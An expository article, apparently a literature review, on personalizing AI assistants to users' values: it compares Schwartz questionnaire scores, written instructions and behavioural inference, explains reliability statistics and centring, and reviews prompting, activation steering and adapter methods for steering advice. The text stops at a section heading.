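# Stated versus inferred values as targets for personalizing AI assistants

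## Three ways to find out what a person values

AI assistants can adapt the length and tone of their answers to each user. They can also adapt the substance, because a user who asks whether to change career or move closer to family needs advice that takes account of what matters to her. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. To learn how a user ranks such values, an assistant can use a questionnaire, what she writes about her wishes, or what she does.

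Suppose a user named Dana fills in a values questionnaire and scores high on tradition, the wish to keep up cultural, family or religious customs. On the assistant's settings page, she has written "challenge my assumptions". In most of her chats, she asks for help getting ahead at work, with tasks like a self-review, a pay negotiation or an email to a director. One evening she asks whether to accept a promotion in a city four hours from her parents, who count on her for the family's religious holidays.

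An assistant that relied on the questionnaire would start with her family. It might suggest asking the firm for those weeks off, and it would treat turning down the job as sensible. If it followed the written instruction, it would press her on whether her parents really expect so much, and whether she wants the work or only the title. If it relied on her chat history, it would treat the promotion as her goal and move on to the salary.

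All three sources may be right about Dana. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In Schwartz (2022), *Understanding values*, tradition is opposite self-direction, the value closest to "challenge my assumptions". Achievement is on a different axis, opposite concern for other people's welfare. Schwartz adds that people can pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Dana may be traditional at home and ambitious at the office, and use the assistant only at the office. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had a language model infer the values of 20 people from about a month of casual chat. The model rated tradition lower and self-direction higher than the participants did in their own questionnaires. This could be because people seldom discuss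 the traditional side of their lives with a chatbot, or because the model is biased.

### Values and preferences

A value is a broad goal, such as security, achievement or care for others, that guides a person across many situations. A preference is a liking for one option over another in a particular matter, such as short answers over long ones. Schwartz holds that each person ranks values by importance, and that almost any action bears on several of them, so behaviour depends on the trade-off between those values. A person's scores on a whole set of values make up a value profile.

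Developers of language models have worked mostly with preferences, collecting people's choices between alternative answers and training the model to favor the chosen ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating such data as an adequate representation of values. A preference, in the mathematical sense, only orders two options and leaves out the reason for the order. They model a decision in stages. A person evaluates the options under several concepts, such as kindness and prudence, weighs those evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides. An observer sees only the decision. If Dana takes a promotion, ambition would explain it, but so would a wish to send money home, which her family may regard as a duty.

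Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give a more formal example, in which somebody buys ten apples and then two oranges. A stronger liking for apples explains the purchases, but so does an absurd utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Without further assumptions about what people are like, nobody can tell from the purchases which explanation is right. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) considers a person who has no preference between the options because her values do not settle the matter. She still has to pick something, and a system trained on her picks will learn a preference she never had.

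Inferring choices from values is no more reliable than inferring values from choices. Dana's high score on tradition is not enough to predict her decision about the promotion, which also depends on her beliefs. Yun and colleagues distinguish beliefs, meaning what a person takes to be true, from both values and preferences. Two people with identical value profiles could choose differently because one of them thinks their parents will manage alone. A preference for bullet points probably reflects no value.

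Poole and Jahanbakhsh nevertheless favour the value profile. They argue that ratings and demonstrations are "fragmentary and situationally bound", whereas a profile can apply to situations the person has never faced. This is a good reason to want a profile, but the language model in a personalized assistant still has to work out which values a new situation involves and what action they support.

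### Questionnaire, written instruction and behaviour

A validated questionnaire is one that researchers have tested to check that its scores are consistent and measure what they are meant to measure. Yun et al. and Poole and Jahanbakhsh both use Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which respondents read descriptions of people and rate how much they resemble each one. Its revised form has 57 items and scores 19 values.

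A person's stated values are those she reports, either in a questionnaire or by direct specification, which is her own written account of what she values or how the assistant should behave. Her inferred values are those a system attributes to her through behavioural inference, which means estimating values or preferences from conversations, choices, ratings or usage. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference.

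The questionnaire gives everyone the same items on the same scale, so a researcher can compare respondents, but no item concerns assistants. A written instruction addresses the assistant directly, in words and on topics that the user picks, but nobody has tested it as a measure of values. Both are self-reports and depend on how well the person knows herself. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, since one flattering self-image could produce both. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, point to a long line of research on judgement in which the weights people say they give to different considerations only partly match the weights their judgements imply. Statements also tend to be scarce, while behaviour accumulates with every conversation. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes explicit signals as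 often highly informative but sparse.

Ratings of answers fall between stated values and behaviour. As with a questionnaire, a person who rates an answer 80 out of 100 is making a deliberate judgement that she knows somebody will read. But she is judging one concrete answer, so a model has to infer what she values in general from many such scores, as it would from behaviour. Ratings can also differ from unprompted behaviour. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four models at once without knowing which was which. The model a person rated highest was also the one she would pay most for in 72.3% of cases. Explicit measures of this kind agreed with behavioural signals, such as which model she spoke to first and how much she wrote to it, in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% for picking at random. Those signals are crude, and a person may write more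 to a model because it has misunderstood her. Even so, a system that learns from ratings and one that learns from usage could reach quite different conclusions about the same user.

### Divergence, stability and authority

How far the sources diverge has to be measured, and a gap between them can have several causes. Chen and colleagues list poor self-insight as one cause and mismatched measurement as another. People state priorities in abstract terms ("factual", "creative"), while researchers often measure concrete features of answers, such as length. Preferences may also shift with the request, so no single summary fits them.

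Stability is different from accuracy, because a source can give the same wrong reading year after year, and its reading can change because the person has changed. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the description of desired AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, and 46.8% edited it. The 92.0% figure probably overstates the stability of written wishes somewhat, because people readily agree with their own words. Asking participants to write a new description without seeing the old one would be a harder test.

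When sources conflict, measurement cannot settle which one an assistant should follow. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a user who is learning a new subject and keeps requesting direct answers. Her requests may reflect what satisfies her in the moment but work against her goal of learning. Even with perfect data on her behaviour, a designer could not decide whether to give her the answers without a view on whether an assistant should give more weight to people's habits or to their considered aims.

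### Consistency, validity and rank correlation

Researchers check a questionnaire's internal consistency by asking whether the items meant to measure one value rise and fall together across respondents. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where K is the number of items. Take three items on tradition, each with a variance of 1 across a group. If people answer them independently of one another, the total score has a variance of 3, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/3) = 0. If the items correlate at 0.5 with one another, the variance of the total rises to 6, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Identical answers to all three would bring it to 1.

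Alpha also depends on the number of items. With only two items that correlate at 0.5, it drops to 0.67, even though the items agree as well as before. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, report that acceptable values in the literature run from 0.70 to 0.95, and warn that a very high alpha may mean that several items are the same question in different words. Short versions of the PVQ often fall below that range. In *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, a 21-item version with two items for most values gave an alpha of 0.43 for tradition.

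Alpha describes a group rather than the one person an assistant serves. For a single score, Tavakol and Dennick recommend the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of (1 − reliability). With a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.75, the error is half a point. Dana's 4.5 on tradition then means roughly 4 to 5, and a value she scored at 4.2 might actually matter more to her than tradition.

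Test-retest stability is the correlation between two rounds of the same questionnaire. Suppose four people score 2, 3, 4 and 5 on tradition in January, and 3, 2, 5 and 4 in June. The correlation is 0.60. If everyone had gone up by one point instead, it would have been 1, because a correlation reflects people's positions relative to one another and ignores a shift they all share. A low correlation can come from a noisy questionnaire or from people who really changed. *Evaluating the measurement properties of patient-reported outcome measures for young adults*, a systematic review of health questionnaires, rated all nine test-retest studies as doubtful, partly because it was unclear whether the patients had stayed the same between rounds.

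Under the professional standards for testing in the United States, a test is valid to the degree that evidence and theory support a given reading of its scores for a given purpose (Shepard, 2016). Suppose 100 people with high tradition scores and 100 with low ones each choose between two drafts of advice, one of which gives weight to family custom. If 70 of the high scorers and 40 of the low scorers choose that draft, the scores have some validity for tailoring advice. If 55 in each group choose it, the scores are useless for that purpose, however consistent they are. Evidence for one use does not automatically transfer to another. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, found that the revised PVQ predicted survey measures of prosocial behaviour, mental health and environmental behaviour among psychology students better than two rival instruments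 did. That supports its use in research on such behaviour, but a separate experiment has to establish whether people get better advice from an assistant that knows their scores.

To compare two profiles of the same person, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Here are five of Dana's values, with invented ranks:

| Value | Rank in questionnaire | Rank inferred from chat | Squared difference |
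|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Care for close others | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Achievement | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Without ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of values. For Dana that is 1 − 216/120 = −0.80, so the two profiles are nearly the reverse of each other. The coefficient gives the top and bottom of the list equal weight. If two profiles were identical except that the first two values were swapped, it would be 0.90, and it would be the same if the last two were swapped instead. For an assistant that acts only on a user's leading values, the first swap matters far more. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, whose method picks two values for each query, therefore also report the overlap among the top values.

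### How a profile reaches the model

The simplest method is for the developer to put a description of the user in the prompt, before the conversation, so that the model reads it along with her question. Kirk and colleagues note that deployed assistants typically personalize this way. Memory, the notes an assistant stores about a user for later conversations, is commonly added to the prompt too, but the system writes these notes and the user may never look at them.

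Training changes the model itself. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people's ratings and had it learn a string of numbers for each person that takes up the space of ten tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their written descriptions averaged 175 tokens for demographic facts alone and 581 for those facts plus a summary of the person's preferences. The learned version takes less compute to run, but users cannot read or correct it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also add a direction for each chosen value to the model's internal activations while it writes. All these techniques are forms of steering, or changing a model's answers toward a target.

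In principle, developers can use any of these sources with any of these personalization methods. For example, they can put questionnaire scores or chat history into a prompt, or train a model on them. An experiment that compares a prompt built from written wishes with a model trained on ratings therefore changes both the source and the method. If the trained model does better, that alone doesn't show that ratings are a better guide to what a person wants.

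## The Schwartz values questionnaire, its stability and its link to behaviour

The PVQ, the questionnaire that Dana filled in, is based on a theory of why people have values. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) traces values to three requirements of human life: bodily needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive and prosper. Because everyone faces these requirements, Schwartz expects people in all cultures to recognise much the same values, even if they rank them differently.

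### A circle of 19 values

Schwartz arranges values in a circle and places two close together if the same action can serve both. A year of travel may satisfy a wish for novelty and pleasure, which are neighbours on the circle, but it does little for a wish for safety, which lies on the other side. The further apart two values are, the more likely that pursuing one interferes with the other. The theory specifies only the order of the values, so the exact distances between them have no meaning.

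Schwartz arranges values in a circle, and the borders between them are partly a matter of convenience, like those between colours on a colour wheel. He first divided the circle into ten values. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided it into 19, for instance by separating power over people from power through wealth. Researchers who need less detail can merge the 19 into four groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence.

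| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thought) | Freedom to develop one's own ideas and abilities |
| | Self-direction (action) | Freedom to decide what one does |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society |
| | Power (dominance) | Control over people |
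| | Power (resources) | Control over material and social resources |
| Conservation | Face | A secure public image, without humiliation |
| | Security (personal) | Safety in one's own surroundings |
| | Security (societal) | Safety and stability in the wider society |
| | Tradition | Keeping up cultural, family or religious customs |
| | Conformity (rules) | Obeying rules, laws and formal obligations |
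| | Conformity (interpersonal) | Not upsetting or harming other people |
| Self-transcendence | Humility | Recognising how little one matters in the larger scheme |
| | Benevolence (dependability) | Being someone one's own group can rely on |
| | Benevolence (caring) | The welfare of the people one is close to |
| | Universalism (concern) | Equality, justice and protection for everyone |
| | Universalism (nature) | Preserving the natural environment |
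| | Universalism (tolerance) | Accepting people who are different |

Hedonism, face and humility lie on the borders between groups. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) puts each in the group with which it correlated more highly in most samples, and the table uses the same grouping.

Their data came from 53,472 people, who answered in 32 language versions. To test the circle, they used multidimensional scaling, which plots the values as points on a plane so that more highly correlated values lie closer together. In the pooled data, the 19 values fell in exactly the predicted order. Most of the 49 groups resembled the pooled result when analysed separately, but Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from it on one of the two dimensions.

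The circle summarises correlations across many people, so one person can still rate two opposite values highly. A designer should not treat such a profile as a mistake in the answers.

### Scoring and centring

Each of the 57 items describes a person in one sentence, and three items measure each value. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) quotes the women's version of one item for benevolence (caring): "It is important to her to take care of people she is close to". Respondents rate how similar this person is to them on a six-point scale: "not like me at all" (1), "not like me" (2), "a little like me" (3), "moderately like me" (4), "like me" (5) and "very much like me" (6).

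The scale has four degrees of similarity and two of dissimilarity. People tend to think it socially desirable to call values important, so most answers fall on the "like me" side, where the extra options allow finer distinctions.

A value's raw score is the mean of its three items. Researchers then usually centre it:

centred score = mean of the value's three items − mean of all 57 items

Suppose a respondent's answers average 4.2 across the questionnaire, and she answers 5, 4 and 6 to the tradition items. Her raw score for tradition is 5.0 and her centred score is 5.0 − 4.2 = +0.8, so tradition matters more to her than her average value. A second respondent gives the same three answers but averages 5.3 overall. His centred score is −0.3, which puts tradition below his average.

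Centring corrects for differences in how people use the scale. Some respondents agree with almost any statement (acquiescence), so all their raw scores are high. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centred scores for comparing people's priorities and for correlating values with other variables. Schwartz argues that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure how important a value is relative to the others (quoted in Borg and Bardi, 2016, *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*). Centring subtracts the same number from all of a person's scores, so the order of her values stays the same. It also adds a zero point, so a positive score marks a value that she rates above her own average.

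Centring also discards information. Borg and Bardi argue that a person who gives low ratings throughout may be less guided by values than other people are. In five samples, respondents' mean ratings correlated at 0.978 or higher with the main dimension on which people's ratings differed. That dimension accounted for between 27% and 46% of the variance, and centring removes nearly all of it.

A third respondent might answer "a little like me" to all three tradition items and average 2.2 overall. Her centred score would be +0.8, the same as the first respondent's, though she hardly identifies with tradition. An assistant that had only the centred scores would give family custom the same weight when advising either of them. Keeping the overall mean alongside the centred scores would avoid this.

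Centring changes correlations too. One person's 19 centred scores add to zero, so a high score on one value means lower scores on others, which makes values look more opposed. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which power correlated with the personality trait of agreeableness at −0.57 with centred scores, but only −0.25 with raw ones. Effect sizes from two studies of values are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same scoring method.

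A centred score of +0.8 is also much more informative for some values than for others. Across the 49 groups, the median centred score was +0.79 for benevolence (caring), about +0.6 for both kinds of self-direction, −0.72 for tradition, and below −1.3 for the two kinds of power. A score of +0.8 is therefore typical for benevolence but unusual for tradition. An assistant that acts only on each user's top values will treat most users as caring and independent, which is accurate but does little to distinguish them.

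### How precise one score is

The 19 values had a mean alpha of 0.70 in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, but achievement averaged only 0.60, personal security 0.58 and humility 0.47. An alpha of 0.60 implies a standard error of measurement of 0.63 standard deviations in one person's score. The four broad groups of values averaged 0.84, which lowers the error to 0.40. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that no set of similar items can capture humility, because it combines self-restraint with putting others first.

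A designer therefore has to trade detail for precision. Dana's questionnaire can show fairly reliably that she leans towards conservation. It is less reliable in showing how much achievement matters to her, which is what she most needs the assistant to understand when she asks about a promotion. It may also fail to separate her wish to succeed from a wish for power. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that achievement and the two kinds of power were distinct in only 22 of the 49 groups by their strictest statistical criterion. One achievement item, about having people recognise what one achieves, often worked partly as a measure of dominance.

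Shorter versions of the questionnaire are less reliable. The 57-item version has a mean alpha of 0.76 when scored for the original ten values, compared with 0.57 for the 21-item version. Schwartz gives completion times of 4 to 8 minutes for the long version and 2 to 5 for the short one. Saving those few minutes doesn't seem worth the lower reliability for a product that will rely on the answers for months.

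### Stability over time

Schwartz and Cieciuch describe a person's values as a "relatively enduring" hierarchy, but their respondents filled in the questionnaire only once. A high alpha is not evidence that people would give the same answers a year later. Testing this requires a longitudinal study, which questions the same people at least twice and can detect two different kinds of change.

Rank-order stability is the test-retest correlation, which ignores any shift that everyone shares. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average score. Suppose everyone in a group rises 0.4 points on tradition and falls 0.4 points on achievement over five years. Rank-order stability is perfect for both values, but a person who first scored 0.5 points higher on achievement than on tradition now scores 0.3 points higher on tradition. An assistant that still uses her old profile will give her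 advice that no longer suits her. For personalization, the most useful figure would be the correlation between one person's first and second profiles across all 19 values.

Measurement error makes people look less stable than they are. If a scale has a reliability of 0.70 and nobody changes, two rounds will correlate at only about 0.70. To estimate how stable the underlying value is, researchers can divide the observed correlation by the reliability, so that an observed 0.56 becomes 0.80. The correction is rough, partly because alpha is only an estimate of reliability. But without it, a noisy value such as humility would seem to change faster than one the questionnaire measures well.

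Age differences hint at how large mean-level change might be. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the values that language models express, used answers from 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. People aged 20 to 39 scored 0.31 points below the survey average on tradition and 0.33 above it on stimulation. People over 80 scored 0.43 above the average on tradition and 0.50 below it on stimulation. Benevolence hardly varied with age.

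Some of these gaps may reflect differences between generations rather than ageing, since people over 80 grew up under different conditions from people in their twenties. Even if ageing explained the whole gap on tradition, scores would change by an average of less than 0.02 points a year. The total change would remain smaller than the error in a single score for a long time.

Particular events may change values more. Borg and Bardi cite work by Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) in which the relative importance of people's values changed as they went through transitions they had chosen, such as migrating to another culture. Dana's promotion would be a milder transition of this sort. If an assistant used her present profile to advise her to move, the profile might fit her less well afterwards. It would make sense to offer her the questionnaire again after a move, a new job or a birth, as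 well as at fixed intervals. Everyday preferences, such as how long she likes answers to be, can change much faster and need separate treatment.

### From values to behaviour

Schwartz holds that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. This implies that if a behaviour or attitude correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle of values. Religiosity, for example, usually correlates most positively with tradition and least positively, or most negatively, with hedonism. When the correlations don't follow this pattern, Schwartz suspects that the behaviour or attitude has several different motives.

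The strength of the link depends on how researchers measure behaviour. In many studies, including the comparison by Hanel and colleagues, participants report both their values and their behaviour in surveys. A flattering self-image can then inflate the correlation, because people may say that helping others matters to them and that they often help, whether or not they do. Observed behaviour, such as donation records or reports from colleagues, avoids this overlap, but a single act depends heavily on money, time and who else is present. A total over many acts is a fairer test of a broad value, for the same reason that three items measure it better than one.

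Han and colleagues' data are close to what an assistant needs, although they cover judgements rather than actions. The researchers took 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, a Reddit forum or a newspaper advice column, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. About 46 people rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, then completed the 21-item PVQ. For each of the 520 answers, the researchers correlated the ratings with the raters' scores on each of the ten values. Of these 5,200 correlations, 549 were statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction.

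So for roughly nine in ten pairs of an answer and a value, the value score gave little indication of who would agree with the answer. Some of the 549 are also flukes. With 46 raters, a correlation of at least 0.3 turns up by chance about 4% of the time, or more than 200 times in 5,200 pairs. And a correlation of 0.3 is modest when the aim is to serve one person. If scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, about 60% of the people who score above the median on the value will also rate the answer above the median, compared with 40% of those who score below it. An assistant that picked answers on this basis would do better than chance but would often be wrong.

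One answer to a question about loneliness recommended getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. Agreement with this advice correlated at +0.49 with achievement, −0.40 with tradition and −0.34 with benevolence, although most readers would probably expect it to appeal to people who value tradition and benevolence. Perhaps people who are close to their families found the advice too obvious to identify with. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a person who holds a particular value, only 9 of the 80 answers correlated with that value among human raters. A user's value scores are therefore a limited guide to which advice she will identify with.

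Han and colleagues ran a similar check on ValueNet, an older dataset in which annotators had labelled everyday actions with values. For each of 20 actions, they asked 40 people whether they would do or say such a thing. Nine of the actions correlated with at least one value on the PVQ, but only one correlated with the value on its label. Han and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the annotators' biases and stereotypes, but their sample is too small to establish that. With ten values tested per action, chance alone could produce a significant correlation for about eight of the 20 actions, and 40 respondents are too few to detect most weak correlations. The check still gives a reason to be cautious about inferring a person's values from a single action.

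### PVQ scores as the truth about a person

Han and colleagues treat PVQ scores as the "ground truth" about their participants' values and defend this choice in an appendix. They argue that behaviour is a poor guide because people do not always act on their values and may be following social expectations. They acknowledge that self-report also has limits, but consider it one of the most practical and best-tested methods available. They add that the PVQ's format reduces the worst problems.

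To limit socially desirable answers, the PVQ asks respondents how similar a described person is to them, not what they would do or whether they agree with a statement. The participants were also anonymous. The format probably helps, but respondents can still easily see that taking care of close friends sounds better than telling people what to do. Centring removes a general tendency to rate everything as important, but not a selective tendency to rate the admirable values up and the others down. Caring came near the top and power at the bottom in most of the 49 groups. A real human hierarchy of values would produce that result, but so would a shared idea of what a good person is like. A user who fills in a questionnaire for her own assistant is also not anonymous. She knows that a company will store her answers and that the assistant will treat her according to them.

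Limited self-knowledge is harder to deal with. Schwartz designed the PVQ for people who have never put their values into words, assuming that they can still recognise them in somebody else. Respondents compare the described person with themselves, rather than the reverse, which Schwartz and Cieciuch think keeps their attention on the one goal in the description and away from the rest of their self-image. Han and colleagues add that the PVQ grounds its questions in concrete scenarios and behaviours. This is the weakest part of their defence, because the item about taking care of people contains no scenario, and Schwartz says that the instruments deliberately avoid specifying a context, since values are supposed to hold across situations. When Yun and colleagues inferred participants' values from chat, some of those participants doubted their own PVQ answers.

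The missing context is a particular problem for Dana, who may rank her values differently at home and at work. Schwartz accepts that a person's priorities in one setting can vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can reword the instructions to ask only about work or family. A developer of an office assistant could ask only about work.

Users' scores are hard to compare across cultures. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested whether people with the same level of a value give the same answers in every group, a condition called scalar invariance. This condition failed for all four groups of values, so a difference between two countries' averages may come from translation or answering habits. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) describes the same problem with the 21-item version in Europe. An assistant that identified "unusually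 traditional" users by comparing them with a global average would partly be sorting them by nationality.

The results are better for comparing people's priorities and how values relate to other things. These comparisons require only that the items reflect each value to the same degree everywhere, which held for three of the four groups of values and nearly held for the fourth, self-enhancement. The questionnaire can work well within a single country. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

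Ambiguous items are partly a consequence of the theory. In Han and colleagues' data, each item of the 21-item PVQ correlated with 2.62 values on average. They argue that neighbouring values ought to overlap, and support this with their own benchmark. When agreement with an answer correlated with two values in the same direction, those values were on average 1.59 steps apart on the circle of ten, compared with 3.54 steps when the correlations ran in opposite directions. This fits the theory, but it is weaker support than it seems, because people who score high on one value tend to score high on its neighbours. Even random ratings that happened to correlate with one value would therefore tend to correlate with the next.

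Han and colleagues' strongest defence of the questionnaire is practical, since researchers need some measure of values and no other has been tested as much. But measurement error in the questionnaire limits how closely any other estimate can agree with it. If a scale has a reliability of 0.70, even a perfect measure of people's real values would correlate with their scores at no more than about 0.84, the square root of 0.70. For the 21-item version, whose mean reliability is 0.57, the ceiling is about 0.75. So when a model's estimate of someone's values differs from their PVQ scores, some of the difference may be error in the questionnaire.

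## Steering a model with questionnaire scores

An assistant can have an accurate profile of Dana and still give her generic advice, because the language model still has to work out which of her 19 values a question involves and what they favour. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a system to do this and tested it with real people's PVQ scores. They wanted the advice to reflect the order of a person's values, not to predict that person's choices or produce answers they would agree with.

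Their main reason for preferring the questionnaire to traces of behaviour was that a value profile can apply to dilemmas the person has never faced. Schwartz's theory was also practical to implement because it defines each value in writing, so a language model can judge whether a text involves it, and its circle of values specifies which ones conflict. These are reasons to expect questionnaire scores to work, but not evidence that they work better than behaviour. The paper allows that a deployed system might infer the profile from behaviour if the user gives informed consent and can withdraw it.

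### Profiles and scenarios

The profiles came from 959 people in the United States who completed the 57-item PVQ. Poole and Jahanbakhsh grouped them by their top value and picked eight from each of the 19 groups, choosing people who differed as much as possible. These 152 profiles cover the whole circle, but they do not resemble the general population. Sixteen rank one of the two kinds of power first, although most people rank power near the bottom.

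Language models wrote 1,501 requests for advice, about a dozen for each of 132 pairs of conflicting values. In one, the organiser of a coastal town's summer festival can host a night-time watersports show that she would love to see, but the boats and lights may damage a seagrass bed that volunteers have spent years restoring. Each request came with two short answers, one for each value. Three models checked that both answers were defensible and clearly expressed the intended values. The final test used 132 requests, one per pair, that had not been used to build the system. Each personalization method answered every request once for each profile, which gave 20,064 answers per method.

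These requests describe both sides of the dilemma at length, but real users often write much less. The finding that a quarter of real advice requests involve a value conflict is also based on a small sample. Only 92 of the 10,000 WildChat requests asked for personal advice, and 23 of those contained a conflict.

### Choosing which values to act on

For each request, a language model gives every value a relevance score r of 0 (irrelevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 1 (central). The system multiplies this by u, the person's centred PVQ score:

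s_v = u_v × r_v

The two values with the highest products become the targets. The system also picks up to two relevant values with negative scores for the model to play down. If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual question, the system does not steer the answer.

| Value | Centred score (u) | Relevance (r) | Product (s) | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for close others | +0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | Favour |
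| Self-direction | +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Favour |
| Security | +0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | None |
| Achievement | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | Play down |

In this example, small changes in the scores would not affect the choice of care, but they could affect the choice of self-direction. The product for self-direction is only 0.1 higher than the product for security, a gap well within the measurement error of a single PVQ score. Security would also have replaced self-direction if the model had rated self-direction irrelevant instead of partly relevant. Because the two values lie on opposite sides of the circle, a small change in one relevance score could reverse part of the advice.

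The formula also ranks irrelevant values above some relevant ones. An irrelevant value always gets a product of 0, while a relevant value that the user rates below her own average gets a negative product. An assistant that uses the formula would need an extra rule for requests that involve only values the user cares little about.

Because most people score high on caring and self-direction, the rule would also often select those two values when both are fully relevant. This pattern doesn't show up in the balanced set of 152 profiles, because the set contains as many people whose top value is power over others as people whose top value is caring.

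### Prompting, activation steering and adapters

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested three ways of using the targets, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with open weights. In every condition, the model had to recommend one side clearly, in two to four sentences, without naming any values.

Targeted prompting puts only the selected values and their definitions in the prompt and tells the model to favour the targets over the lower-priority values. It requires no training and works with any model.

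Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it writes. At each layer of the network, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers took about 137 pairs of answers per value, where one answer expressed the value and the other did not, and found the main direction in which the activations differed. During writing, they add the directions for the two targets:

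h ← h + α(v₁ + v₂)

Here h is the activation, v₁ and v₂ are the directions for the two values, and α is the steering strength. The paper applies the steering in a band of middle and later layers, with α set to 1.

The remaining method, LoRA-DPO, trains a small adapter for each value. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. At the rank of 16 used here, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the adapter on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer in each pair was the one that expressed the value, whether or not anybody liked it. The same 19 adapters can therefore serve every user, whereas fine-tuning on personal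 ratings needs data from each user.

### How closely the answers matched the profiles

To score an answer, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly it reflected each value, from 1 to 6. They then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's PVQ scores, using only the values relevant to the request. A language model also graded each answer's logic from 1 to 5. They repeated the test on Qwen3-8B and also tested the prompt-only methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

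| Method | Llama: rank correlation | Llama: logic | Qwen: rank correlation | Gemini: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographics in prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full profile in prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | – |
| Activation steering + targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | – |
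| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | – |
| Adapters + targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | – |

Telling the model a person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics made almost no difference. The full profile helped, and the targeted prompt helped more on all three models. Adapters combined with the targeted prompt came closest to the profiles. Compared with the targeted prompt alone, they raised the correlation by 0.15 on Llama but only 0.05 on Qwen, perhaps because Qwen follows written instructions better. A developer whose model follows instructions well may not need to train adapters.

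One published example shows what a shift in these numbers can mean. A photographer or writer can take a funded six-month residency to document street vendors, but three older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on this person's help. The user's profile ranks achievement, self-direction and wealth highly. The model advised staying at home when it had no profile, but recommended the residency under every method that used one. The answer based on the full profile also claimed that the user cares less about "face-to-face relationships", which staying would serve. The model had apparently misread "face", Schwartz's term for a good public image.

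Stronger personalization came with lower marks for logic. On Llama, the average fell from 4.00 without personalization to 3.41 with adapters and the targeted prompt, and to 3.16 with activation steering and the targeted prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these drops partly reflect a bias in the grading model against certain values. Even with prompting alone, answers steered towards personally focused values such as achievement scored 3.68, compared with 3.86 for socially focused ones. They also asked 52 people to grade a sample of answers, who gave an average of 4.10 to answers without personalization and 3.88 to those from adapters with the targeted prompt. This drop was much smaller than the one in the model's scores for the same conditions. However, the human graders hardly agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their averages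 suggest that the loss of quality is modest, but don't show how much bias contributed to the model's lower scores.

### Why selection helps

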